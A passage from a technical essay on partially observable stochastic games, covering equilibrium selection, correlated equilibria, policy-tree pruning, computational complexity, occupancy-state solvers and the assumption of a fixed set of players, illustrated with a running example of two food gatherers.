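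Splitting each observation into public and private parts loses no generality, because merging the parts gives back an ordinary POSG. The traditional tree records only what the agent to move cannot distinguish, and Kovařík and colleagues show that one cannot in general recover the public information from it. They credit this kind of decomposition with making large problems such as poker tractable.

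Some economists require policies to depend only on public histories. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023) defines a perfect public equilibrium as a profile of such policies that forms a Nash equilibrium after every public history. This concept suits games whose important information is public, but it would require the gatherers to ignore their own signals.

### The problem of several equilibria

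The one-day game has a single equilibrium at a cost of 2.4, but three at a cost of 3.6 if the patch is still hidden. At the higher cost, a trip after a good signal is worth 1.2 if the other agent stays at home and −0.72 if the other follows its signal. In two of the equilibria, with the roles swapped between them, one agent follows its signal and earns 0.6 on average, while the other stays at home and earns 0. In the third, each agent goes after a good signal with probability 0.625, and both earn 0 on average because each is indifferent between going and staying at home.

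Critics object that a solution of this kind doesn't determine what each agent should do. If each gatherer plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both follow their signals and lose 0.36 on average. This can't happen in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because all equilibria have the same value and any equilibrium policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other. Garrido-Merchán stresses that neither property holds in games in general.

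A common goal doesn't remove the difficulty. If the gatherers pool their harvest at the original cost, they do best when one follows its signal and the other stays at home, which earns the pair 1.2. Both want this, but they may disagree about who should go. If both follow their signals, the pair earns 0.48, and if both stay at home, it earns nothing. Garrido-Merchán describes the same failure among learning systems. In the example, two agents score a point if they send the same symbol. One training run settles on "always 0" and another on "always 1", so each pair succeeds, but an agent from one run scores nothing with a partner from the other.

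Refinements can leave several equilibria. All three equilibria of the costlier game are sequential, because both signals can occur and each policy responds optimally to each. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed ways of choosing among the equilibria that remain. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone, and risk dominance favours one that is safer for an agent unsure what the others will do. These criteria can conflict. Suppose that two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt together, that one who hunts alone earns nothing, and that staying at home always earns 3. Hunting together is better for both, but staying at home is safer, because hunting is worthwhile only for someone more than 75 per cent confident that the other will hunt. A rule that treats the two gatherers alike can't choose which of them should go, so it has to select the random equilibrium, in which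 both earn 0.

Another response is to give the agents a shared signal. If the gatherers in the costlier game toss a coin to decide who may go, each earns 0.3 on average. The loser of the toss has no reason to cheat, since a trip after a good signal would lose 0.72. This is a simple case of a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In general, a mediator draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying, given what it can infer from its own instruction about the others' instructions. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws each agent's part independently.

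Private instructions can achieve more than a public coin. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other.

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| swerve | 6 | 2 |
| go straight | 7 | 0 |

The best Nash equilibrium gives the drivers an expected total payoff of 9.33. Suppose instead that a mediator gives them instructions. Half the time, the mediator tells both to swerve. Otherwise, the mediator picks one at random to go straight and tells the other to swerve. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so going straight is the better choice. A driver told to swerve knows the other will swerve with probability 2/3, and expects 4.67 from either action. Neither gains by disobeying, and the expected total rises to 10.5.

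In a game with several steps, correlated equilibria differ in when the mediator gives its instructions. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, each agent receives a complete policy at the start. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, an agent receives each instruction only when it reaches the relevant information set. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) treats the normal-form condition as much stronger. Garrido-Merchán reverses this order by placing the extensive-form equilibria between the Nash and the normal-form ones. This looks like a mistake, since an agent that sees its whole policy in advance knows more and has more opportunities to profit from disobeying.

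A correlated equilibrium doesn't make the choice unique either, and it requires a coin or a mediator that the original game may not contain. Many theorists therefore accept that there are several equilibria and don't expect the concept to select one. Garrido-Merchán calls Nash equilibrium a good consistency condition and a poor target for learning. On this view, equilibrium narrows down the ways the gatherers could settle who goes to the patch, and they choose among the remaining ways by custom or past experience. That is reasonable for agents with a shared past, but a newcomer who knows every entry in the tuple still can't tell from it which custom the others follow.

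## Other meanings of a solution and what they cost to compute

The gatherers' costlier game has three equilibria, and the equilibrium concept provides no way to choose among them. Other solution concepts address more specific questions: what a team should do, what one player can guarantee itself, which policies a rational agent would never use, and how one agent should act on its beliefs about the others. All of them require much more computation as the game gets longer.

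### The best joint policy for a team

If all agents share one reward function, a planner can look for the joint policy π with the highest value V(π). It doesn't need to consider randomised policies, because the value of a randomised joint policy is an average of the values of deterministic ones, and an average can't exceed the highest of them.

Every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium of the shared-reward game, since a change that raised one agent's reward would raise everyone's. But some Nash equilibria are not team optima. If the gatherers pool their harvest at the original cost of 2.4, they can earn 1.2 together if one follows its signal and the other stays at home. If each instead goes after a good signal with probability 0.625, they earn only 0.75 together, but this is also an equilibrium because neither can improve the total by changing only its own policy.

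When one designer controls all the agents, there is little reason to settle for the 0.75. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give robotic soccer and the distributed control of a power grid as examples of such systems. The concept is less convincing for agents with separate interests, because the gatherer who stays at home earns nothing unless the other shares.

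### What one player can guarantee

The other extreme is a game between two players with directly opposed interests. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*, turn team problems into zero-sum games by giving player 2 the negative of player 1's payoff. If we do this to the one-day gatherers' game, agent 2's only goal is to minimize agent 1's reward. It always goes to the patch, because its presence can halve agent 1's yield and can never increase it. Agent 1 can then do no better than 0, so 0 is the most it can guarantee itself.

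In general, the value of a two-player zero-sum game to player 1 is

v = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of V₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of V₁(π₁, π₂).

In the first expression, player 1 announces a policy and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. In the second, player 2 announces first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal if players may randomise, so neither player is at a disadvantage when announcing first. In matching pennies, for example, a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin can tell the opponent so and still win half the time, as long as the result of the toss stays secret.

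This guarantee is attractive because it requires no assumptions about what the opponent will do. But it makes agent 1 too cautious when the opponent cares about its own reward.

The idea also doesn't extend well beyond two players. Suppose we add a third agent to the gatherers' game. It makes no decisions, and its reward is minus the sum of the other two agents' rewards. The game is now zero-sum, but nothing has changed for the gatherers. Zero-sum games with three players therefore have all the difficulties of games in general.

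### Ruling out policies

A weaker approach only rules out policies that agents will not use. One policy strictly dominates another if it yields more reward whatever the other agents do. It weakly dominates the other policy if it never yields less and sometimes yields more, and very weakly dominates it if it never yields less. The dominating policy may be a random mixture of several policies.

On a single day, a gatherer can follow its signal, do the opposite, always gather or never gather. At the original cost, a trip after a bad signal always loses, so following the signal strictly dominates always gathering, and never gathering strictly dominates doing the opposite of the signal. Following the signal does not yet strictly dominate never gathering, because both earn 0 against a rival who always gathers. But each agent can work out that the other won't always gather, and following the signal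 then earns more than never gathering against both remaining policies.

This is iterated elimination of dominated strategies, and here it reaches the game's only equilibrium in two rounds. It assumes that each agent is rational and knows that the other is too, but not that either guesses the other's policy correctly, which the defence of equilibrium requires. However, elimination often rules out very little. At a cost of 3.6, following the signal and never gathering both survive for each agent, so elimination is consistent with both agents going, only one going, or neither.

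### One agent's best reply to its beliefs

In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP, which takes the standpoint of a single agent. This agent has a belief about the state and about the other agents, including how they decide and what they believe, and chooses the policy with the highest expected return given that belief. Since the others may also have beliefs about this agent, beliefs can nest without end, so in practice the modeller cuts them off at a finite level. Schwartz and colleagues describe an agent at one level as treating the others' policies as solutions to the same kind of problem at a lower level.

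In the costlier one-day game, suppose a level-0 gatherer ignores its rival. It goes out after a good signal, expecting to earn 1.2. A level-1 gatherer assumes that its rival is at level 0, so it stays at home even after a good signal, because a trip would lose 0.72. A level-2 gatherer expects its rival to stay at home, so it goes out after a good signal, and a level-3 gatherer stays at home again. The choice keeps alternating with each added level. At the original cost, it doesn't alternate, because following the signal is the best reply to a rival who also follows it.

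An agent that isn't sure how its rival will act can average over the possibilities. If agent 1 thinks that agent 2 follows its signal with probability q and otherwise stays at home, a trip after a good signal is worth 1.2 − 1.92q. Agent 1 should go if q is below 0.625 and stay at home if q is above it. It doesn't have to select an equilibrium or assume that its rival has selected the same one. This approach suits a robot working among people whom its designer can't instruct, and researchers have adapted it to agents who may leave.

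The main objection is that the reply can be poor when the beliefs are wrong. Two level-2 gatherers each mistake the other for a level-1 agent, so both follow their signals and lose 0.36 each on average. Schwartz and colleagues found a similar risk in larger problems. They combined planning, which searches ahead using a model, with policies learned by trial and error. The combination could beat either method alone when its model of the other agents was correct, but could do worse when the model was wrong.

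### Growing and pruning policy trees

The 2004 algorithm by Bernstein and colleagues combines beliefs about other agents with the elimination of dominated policies. The list of policy trees quickly becomes too long to write out in full and calculate every payoff before eliminating any. If an agent has |A| actions, |O| observations and |Qₜ| trees for t steps, it has |A| × |Qₜ|^|O| trees for t + 1 steps, because each longer tree consists of a first action and a t-step tree for each observation.

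| Steps | Trees per agent, with 2 actions and 2 observations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 2,147,483,648 |

These trees begin with an action, but a gatherer sees a signal before its first action. Its policy is therefore a pair of trees, one for each signal, giving it 128², or 16,384, policies over three days.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step, where each tree is a single action. It then repeats three operations:

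1. It builds every tree that is one step longer from the trees that survived the previous round. This is called an exhaustive backup.
2. It calculates what each new tree earns for every combination of a current state and a tree for each of the other agents. These numbers form the tree's value vector.
3. It prunes any tree that the agent could do without. The agent's belief is now a probability distribution over the combinations of a state and the others' trees. A tree can go if, for every such belief, some other tree does at least as well.

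A linear program can test a tree against all of the infinitely many beliefs at once. It searches for a mixture of the same agent's other trees that earns at least as much as the tested tree for every combination of a state and the other agents' trees. This condition is called very weak dominance. Removing one of agent 1's trees also removes a possibility from agent 2's beliefs, so the algorithm alternates between the agents until it can remove no more trees.

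The last two days of the gatherers' game at the original cost show how much this can save. Once an agent has seen today's signal, it has eight trees, each with an action for today and one for tomorrow after each possible signal. Four of them gather today, which makes the patch sure to be poor tomorrow, so the tree that gathers only today beats the other three. It also does at least as well as the tree that waits today and gathers tomorrow after either signal, because the patch never improves overnight.

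Another tree has the agent wait today and gather tomorrow only after a bad signal. For this tree, the linear program finds a mixture in which the agent waits today, then follows tomorrow's signal with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays at home. If the patch is rich tomorrow, the agent goes there with probability 0.2 under both the tree and the mixture. If it is poor, the agent goes there with probability 0.8 under the tree but only 0.05 under the mixture.

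This leaves three trees: gather today and stop, never gather, or wait today and follow tomorrow's signal. Each is the best choice for some belief. For instance, if the other agent never gathers, waiting for a second signal is best when the probability that the patch is rich is between about 0.14 and 0.73. The next backup produces 2 × 3² = 18 trees instead of 128.

Discarding a short tree also discards every longer tree that would have contained it. Bernstein and colleagues prove that this amounts to iterated elimination of very weakly dominated strategies in the full normal-form game, without the algorithm having to construct that game. Wherever a longer policy contains the discarded tree, the agent can switch to the mixture that dominates the tree without reducing its expected payoff. By Kuhn's theorem, the resulting policy is equivalent to a mixture of complete policies.

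For a team, at least one optimal joint policy survives pruning, so the algorithm only has to pick the best combination at the end. With separate rewards, the remaining policies form a game that still has to be solved, and some of the original equilibria may be missing. A stricter pruning test wouldn't simply fix this. In the earlier example of an empty threat, agent 2's instruction to gather after agent 1 has gathered is strictly worse at that point, so a strict test would remove it. But strict elimination in the whole game would keep the policy containing that instruction, because the instruction doesn't affect agent 2's reward if agent 1 stays at home. Bernstein and colleagues left open whether a step-by-step method could prune only weakly or only strictly dominated strategies.

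They tested the algorithm on the broadcast channel with two nodes, using a computer with two gigabytes of memory. A brute-force version that never pruned ran out of memory after three steps. The pruning version completed the fourth with about 1 per cent of the trees that brute force would have produced, or roughly 330 per agent, and found the plan that earns 3.89 out of 4. Without further savings, a fifth step would start by building about 218,000 trees for each agent. Each tree would need a value for every combination of the five states and the other agent's 218,000 trees, which comes to more than 200 billion numbers per agent. Pruning allowed one extra step on this problem, and they describe the growth in the number of trees as a major bottleneck.

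### How hard the problem is

Complexity theory can show whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. When the number of steps is smaller than the number of states, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a team of two or more agents has a joint policy worth at least a given amount is NEXP-complete. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, contains problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. "Complete" means that the team problem is in this class and is as hard as anything in it.

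| Problem with a finite horizon | Complexity |
|---|---|
| one agent who sees the state (MDP) | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| one agent who does not (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
| a team (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete |
| two competing teams | complete for NEXP with an NP oracle |

No algorithm can solve every team problem in polynomial time, because mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ. Unlike many hardness results, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Most theorists also believe that NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If so, the worst cases take more than exponential time. Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard in the worst case.

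The proof uses a puzzle about covering a square grid with tiles, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Each agent receives a randomly chosen position and must name the tile that belongs there. The two positions may be identical, adjacent or unrelated. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling, so finding a good joint policy means solving the puzzle. The grid can be exponentially large because the agents receive their positions one binary digit at a time.

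A single agent who knew both positions could make up two matching answers on the spot, so the problem is hard because the agents are separated. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues show that it remains NEXP-complete even if the agents could work out the exact state by combining their observations.

Competition makes the problem harder still. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, ask whether one team has policies that give each member a positive expected reward whatever a second team of the same size does. An algorithm that guesses policies for the first team must also check them against every possible response from the second. The problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, where the oracle answers any question from the class NP in a single step. The hardness proof needs at least two members per team because it uses the same kind of separate questioning.

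Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, objects that this question allows for opponents who ruin themselves to do harm. Allen instead asks whether the first team has policies that earn it a positive reward whenever the second team also gets one. This problem is complete for the same class for teams of any size.

Restricting the policies reduces the complexity. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that the cooperative problem is only NP-complete if each agent must choose its actions based only on its latest observation, because such a policy fits in a short table. But a gatherer with such a policy can't remember that it emptied the patch yesterday.

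With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether some policy reaches a given value. Allen points out that this follows from the same result for POMDPs, so the problem is undecidable even with one agent. This is consistent with the proof that discounted games have equilibria, because that proof takes a limit and gives no way to compute it exactly.

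Discounting makes approximation possible in principle. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (Cunha, Castellini and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of steps after which the remaining rewards are worth less than a chosen ε. With γ = 0.95, rewards of at most 3.6 and ε = 0.01, this is 174 steps. Each agent has 2 to the power of (2¹⁷⁴ − 1) trees of that length, which is too many to list.

### The game from a planner's standpoint

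Much of the recent work on longer games avoids listing trees by redefining the state. The agents in a POSG have no shared belief, but a planner that writes everyone's policies in advance can keep one. Cunha and colleagues describe this planner as a trusted third party that gives each agent a decision rule for every step, which tells the agent what to do for each history it might have. The planner doesn't see the agents' private signals, but it knows the rules it has given out, so it can calculate the probability of every combination of a state and one history per agent. This distribution is called the occupancy state.

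On the gatherers' first morning, the occupancy state consists of eight probabilities. For example, the probability is 0.32 that the patch is rich and both signals are good, and 0.08 that it is rich and only agent 1's signal is good. Suppose the planner tells agent 1 to follow its signal and agent 2 to stay at home. Agent 1 then goes to a rich patch with probability 0.4 and to a poor one with probability 0.1, so the expected team reward is 0.4 × 3.6 − 0.1 × 2.4 = 1.2. These rules also determine the next morning's occupancy state.

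If nothing is public except the date, the planner therefore faces a problem with no hidden information and no chance. For a team, the best value from an occupancy state o is

vₜ(o) = max over joint decision rules d of [ρ(o, d) + vₜ₊₁(τ(o, d))],

where ρ is the expected reward at this step and τ(o, d) is the next occupancy state. With discounting, γ multiplies the second term. In a two-player zero-sum game, the maximum becomes the value of a one-step game in which each player chooses its own rule. Cunha and colleagues prove that the reformulation preserves the values of all joint policies, so it preserves the equilibria too.

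Occupancy states also help solvers to generalise. For a fixed joint policy, the value of an occupancy state is an average over the states and histories in it, so it is linear in their probabilities. A team's optimal value is the highest of many such linear functions, which makes it convex. A solver that has found a good policy for one occupancy state can use that policy's linear function as a lower bound on the optimal value of every other. Cunha and colleagues prove a related convexity result for zero-sum games.

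The drawback is the size of the new state. In the gatherers' game, the number of combinations of a patch and two signal histories quadruples each day and passes two million on the tenth. Some team solvers group similar histories or drop old observations. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) points out that the running time remains exponential, and that dropping old observations that contained something important gives worse policies.

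### What solvers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Researchers applied these ideas to general zero-sum games later than to teams. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) notes that nobody had yet used dynamic programming or heuristic search on these games without simplifying what the players observe. Escudie and colleagues compare that paper's method with three others, including their own conservative policy iteration, which keeps one policy per player and improves it in small steps. Their method concentrates on the occupancy states that the current policies lead to, rather than trying to cover them all. CFR+, another method in the comparison, repeatedly shifts each player towards the actions that would have most improved its past results.

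The comparison uses four small games: a contest over the broadcast channel, repeated matching pennies, a problem involving recycling robots, and a version of a standard test in which agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Exploitability is the ε for which the computed policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, so lower values are better.

| Game | Longest horizon tested | Value | Exploitability, conservative policy iteration | Exploitability, CFR+ |
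|---|---|---|---|---|
| broadcast channel | 100 | 1.06 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| matching pennies | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0.03 |
| recycling | 100 | 4.9 | 0.68 | 2 |
| tiger | 10 | −1.97 | 0.24 | 0.3 |

The 2022 method ran out of time beyond horizon 5 in matching pennies and beyond horizon 3 in the other games. The fourth method, which uses a sample of occupancy states in its calculations, got no further than horizon 10, but at that horizon it had the lowest exploitability in the tiger game, 0.18. On the broadcast channel at horizon 100, conservative policy iteration took about a fifth as long as CFR+.

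A horizon of 100 steps is much longer than the four steps reached in 2004, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The earlier algorithm found an exact optimum for a team, whereas these solvers approximate the solution of a two-player contest. The approximation isn't always close. In the recycling game at horizon 100, the error is about a seventh of the game's value.

Much larger problems are manageable if they have enough structure. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) considers teams whose actions and observations involve no chance, as in some route planning for robots. Its test problems scale to millions of states and thousands of observations per agent. The solver builds on a method that improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. This method can get stuck at a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, even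 if two agents could improve it together.

Planners usually rely on simulation in worlds with chance and several independent agents. They represent a belief by a sample of possible situations, each with a state and a guess at the other agents' policies and histories. They then simulate games to estimate which action is best. *POSGGym*, a library by Schwartz and colleagues for testing such methods, has 14 environments, ranging from the broadcast channel to robots moving continuously in two dimensions. Its focus is games with 2 to 10 agents. Modelling other agents' reasoning in detail becomes intractable with hundreds or thousands of agents.

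Large teams are easier to handle if many members are interchangeable. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, count how many agents follow each policy instead of recording which ones do. With 12 interchangeable agents and 8 policy trees, there are about 69 billion ways to assign a tree to each agent, but only 50,388 different counts. Their version of the 2004 algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of agents if the horizon, the numbers of actions and observations, and the number of groups stay fixed. The counting itself adds computation, so the method saves work overall only for large teams.

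## Where the definition needs a fixed set of players

The definition of a POSG includes a set of agents, I = {1, …, n}, that stays the same even when the state changes. Every method for solving a POSG, from policy trees to occupancy states, starts from the known number of agents in this set.

### What depends on the index set

A joint action has exactly n entries. If a third person joins the two gatherers, the list (gather, wait, gather) is not a joint action of their game. If agent 2 moves away, the one-entry list (gather) is not a joint action either.

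The transition function P gives no probabilities for a list of any other length. In the gatherers' game, the 64 numbers in P cover only two gatherers. This is easy to overlook because the game's verbal rules, such as splitting the food equally, apply to any number of people. A modeller who adds a third gatherer needs 256 numbers, and one who lets the population vary needs a separate rule for each population size. Bernhard and Deschamps (2016) do this in *Dynamic equilibrium in games with randomly arriving players*, with a different equation for the next state and different payoffs for each number of players present.

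P also returns one observation per agent at every step, so each agent's history begins when the game does and grows at every step until the end. The definition doesn't allow an agent's history to begin later, such as on day 5, or its observations to stop when it leaves.

Each agent also has a single reward function for the whole run, which must return a number for every state, including those in which the agent is gone. If a firm closes in its third year, the modeller still has to give it a profit for the tenth. The obvious choice is zero, which makes closing as good as staying open and breaking even.

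Finally, the Nash condition has to hold "for every agent i", which means n inequalities if I is fixed. If the population changes, "every agent" might mean everyone present at the start, everyone present at a given step, or everyone who ever takes part. If agents can create other agents, the policies help determine who takes part, so the set of inequalities depends on the policies being tested.

### A third gatherer

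The number of players also changes what each should do. In the one-day game at the original cost of 2.4, the only equilibrium with two agents is for each to gather after a good signal and wait after a bad one. Suppose a third agent joins, with its own signal of the same quality, and all three follow this rule.

If the patch is rich, each of agent 1's two rivals has a good signal with probability 0.8, independently.

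| Others who go to a rich patch | Probability | Agent 1's share of the food |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 6 |
| one | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 3 |
| both | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 2 |

The average share is 0.24 + 0.96 + 1.28 = 2.48, so a trip after a good signal is worth

0.8 × 2.48 − 2.4 = −0.416.

With one rival, the same trip was worth 0.48. Agent 1 now does better by staying at home, so the two-player rule is no longer an equilibrium. If all three agents followed it, each would lose 0.208 on average, since good signals come half the time.

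To find an equilibrium that treats the three alike, let each go after a good signal with probability q. Given that the patch is rich, another agent then goes with probability x = 0.8q, and agent 1's average share is

6 × [(1 − x)² + 2x(1 − x)/2 + x²/3] = 6 − 6x + 2x².

An agent randomises only if going and staying are worth the same. This requires 0.8 × (6 − 6x + 2x²) = 2.4, or 2x² − 6x + 3 = 0. The solutions are (3 ± √3)/2, and only the smaller one, x ≈ 0.634, is a probability. Dividing by 0.8 gives q ≈ 0.79. After a bad signal, a trip still always loses on average, so all three agents wait.

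Each agent earns 0 on average in this equilibrium, whereas the original two earned 0.24 each. The larger game has six other equilibria. In three of them, two agents follow their signals and the third stays at home. In the other three, one agent follows its signal and the other two each follow a good signal with probability 0.54. Adding one agent therefore raises the number of equilibria from one to seven, and the agents now have to settle who holds back.

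### What the theorems assume

Nash's theorem covers a POSG with a finite horizon because the game's normal form has finitely many players, each with finitely many strategies. A game with infinitely many players may have no equilibrium, even if each player has only finitely many choices. *A note on discontinuity and approximate equilibria in games* attributes this result to a 1969 paper by Peleg.

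In one such example, each person in an infinite sequence decides whether to go to a patch. Staying at home earns 0. Going earns 1 if only finitely many people go, and −1 if infinitely many do. When people randomise independently, the probability that infinitely many go is always either 0 or 1, and no one person can change it. If the probability is 1, everyone prefers to stay at home, so nobody goes. If it is 0, everyone prefers to go, so infinitely many do. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the game has no equilibrium.

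The fixed-point argument fails here because the payoffs are not continuous. Two lists of policies can agree for the first million people and still lead to opposite payoffs, since the choices of finitely many people don't affect whether infinitely many go.

*The possibility of impossible stairways* (Voorneveld, 2010) shows that infinitely many players with identical payoffs can each have a dominant strategy and still get the lowest possible payoff when they all play one. This can't happen in a finite team. Starting from the best joint policy, one could switch the members to their dominant strategies one at a time. No switch would lower the common payoff, so the resulting joint policy would be as good as the original. This argument fails for an infinite team because the switching never finishes.

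The fixed-point argument also needs the best replies to belong to the same agents as the original policies.

The amount of computation needed to find a solution also depends on n. In the gatherers' game, the set of joint actions, the set of joint policies and P all grow exponentially with the number of agents.

| Gatherers | Joint actions | Numbers in P | Deterministic joint policies for one day |
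|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 1,048,576 |

Treating the other agents as one large opponent doesn't avoid this. Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that the combined opponent's action set grows exponentially with the number of agents combined. Without an upper limit on n, these tables have no maximum size.

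### Four assumptions in one

Assuming a fixed set of players means assuming that the number of players is constant, bounded, and known to everyone, and that the players keep their identities over time. A game can satisfy some of these four assumptions but not others.

A game can have an equilibrium even if the number of players changes. In Bernhard and Deschamps's model, at most one newcomer arrives at each step, with a probability that depends on how many players are already there. Everyone always knows the current number of players and can base decisions on it. One solves the game backwards from the last step, with a one-step game for each state and each possible number of players. Bernhard and Deschamps prove that the finite-horizon game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if players may randomise.

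That proof still bounds the number of players, because with at most one arrival per step, a game of T steps has at most T players. For games without a last step, Bernhard and Deschamps find the problem manageable only with a limit on the number of players present. Sharma and colleagues also need a cap, N, to extend Fink's theorem to agents who create other agents.

A limit on how many players are present at once is weaker than a limit on how many ever take part. A patch that never has more than three gatherers at a time could have hundreds over a century. Fink's theorem needs a finite list of everyone who plays, so a limit of three at a time isn't enough unless newcomers reuse the player numbers of those who left.

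Some games have an equilibrium even though the number of players has no upper bound. In *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games*, Myerson lets the number of players of each type follow a Poisson distribution, which has no maximum, and proves that an equilibrium exists. Each actual game still has a finite number of players, unlike a game with an endless row of people.

In Myerson's model, players don't know how many others there are, but they know the probability of each possible number. Milchtaich observes in *Random-Player Games* that most models instead assume a finite number of players that is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the number, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Dropping this assumption takes more care than adding another uncertain fact to the state.

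In Milchtaich's example, a game has either one player or a million identical players, with equal probability. The usual model of private information gives each player a belief at every possible state. If all players are alike and have no further information, that belief has to be the prior, so each player thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of being alone. But someone who finds themselves in the game should put the odds at a million to one against being alone. The usual model fails because it assigns beliefs to players even in states where they don't exist.

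This error can change the solution of the gatherers' game. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all three gatherers are in the area or only two of them, picked at random. A gatherer is certain to be there in the first case and has a 2/3 chance of being there in the second. Given that it is there, the probability that all three are present is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6. When everyone present follows their signal, a trip after a good signal is worth 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × (−0.416), or about −0.06, so following the signal is not an equilibrium. Using the coin's 0.5 instead of 0.6 gives about +0.03, which makes following the signal look like an equilibrium.

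Sometimes players don't even know how likely each number of players is. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, in *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players*, study people who each choose one of several resources, such as roads, that get worse as more people use them. The players know only an upper limit n on their number, and each plans for the worst case. When all players use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is to act as if all n were present. If the resources worsen linearly with use, not knowing the number never hurts the players and usually helps them.

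The gatherers benefit in a similar way from not knowing how many of them there are. If they know only that there may be up to three and plan for three, each goes after a good signal with probability 0.79. If only two are there, each earns about 0.35, compared with 0.24 if both had known. They earn more because planning for three makes them hold back, which two gatherers who knew their number could not do in equilibrium.

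The remaining assumption, lasting identity, is easy to miss because it can fail while the number of players stays constant. Suppose agent 2 empties the patch on Monday and a stranger takes its place overnight. There are still two gatherers, and both know it. But the stranger doesn't know the patch is empty, so it can't follow a policy that depends on agent 2's history. Agent 2's value in the Nash condition would also sum the rewards of two different people.

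Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, distinguish turnover, in which agents join or leave permanently, from absence, in which they leave and come back. In their view, turnover breaks the assumption of a fixed set of agents, while absence only complicates it. They also hold that a change in an agent's capabilities breaks the assumption, because it changes what the agent can contribute. That seems too strict for a POSG, where the state can record, for example, that a firefighter's equipment is damaged while the firefighter remains the same agent.

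| Result | What it requires of the players |
|---|---|
| Nash's theorem | a finite list of players |
| Kuhn's theorem | players who keep their identities and memories |
| Fink's theorem | a finite list of players who keep their identities |
| Iterated elimination of dominated strategies | players who know who the others are and what they want |
| Bernhard and Deschamps on random arrivals | a bound and a known current number, but not a constant one |
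| Myerson on Poisson games | known probabilities for the number, but no bound |

### Closed and open systems

Computer scientists call a system closed if its set of agents is fixed and open if it isn't. Albrecht and Stone define a closed system as one with a constant number of agents who all start at the same time, and an open system as one that agents may enter or leave at any time, perhaps without telling the others. Virtually all the work in their 2018 survey assumes a closed system.

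Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the terms differently in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, calling a system closed if its designer controls every agent and the composition of the team is fixed. In their open system, each run starts with a randomly drawn team of controlled and uncontrolled agents, which doesn't change during the run. Each run is therefore closed in Albrecht and Stone's sense, and the usual tuple describes it once the team is drawn. The model behind *TANDEM* (2026) lets agents enter and leave during a run, which the tuple doesn't allow for.

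Modellers had good reasons to prefer closed systems. Sharma and colleagues mention that they are mathematically simpler and make it easier to study equilibria and how much experience a learner needs. Saleh Abadi and Soh know of no implementation of two standard learning algorithms, DQN and MAPPO, that can handle observations or action sets of unlimited size, so in their experiments they fill the places of missing agents with dummy values and block unavailable actions.

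Many real situations are open. In a market, for example, new firms enter from outside, and existing firms have to set output without knowing how many competitors they will face next year. Bernhard and Deschamps argue that existing theory had trouble with this because its dynamic models fixed the number of players, and its models with a random number of players were generally static. In other situations, the players' own actions change the population, as when a cell divides or a company spins off part of its business.

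Robots and firefighting crews leave when they run out of supplies. In *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues consider crews that have to work together on large wildfires but can't radio each other. If a crew's partner leaves, the crew can tell only from a fire that should be shrinking but keeps burning at the same intensity. After enough such observations, the crew may do better to join another crew at a different fire. In the paper's simulations, crews that allowed for departures did better than crews that ignored them.

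Some work on open systems still uses the POSG. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (2026) reports on a contest for open systems in wildfire fighting, cybersecurity and ride-sharing, and models each domain as a POSG. In the version of the wildfire domain that Saleh Abadi and Soh use, a firefighter who is away recharging stays in the set of agents, but the only action available is to do nothing.

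## First view: list every player who could ever take part

The modeller lists everyone who could ever take part, records in the state who is present, and gives the absent ones a single empty action. For example, a firefighter who is recharging stays in the set of agents but can only wait. On this view, a fixed set of players is only bookkeeping, because the set I contains every potential player, whether or not they are at the patch today.

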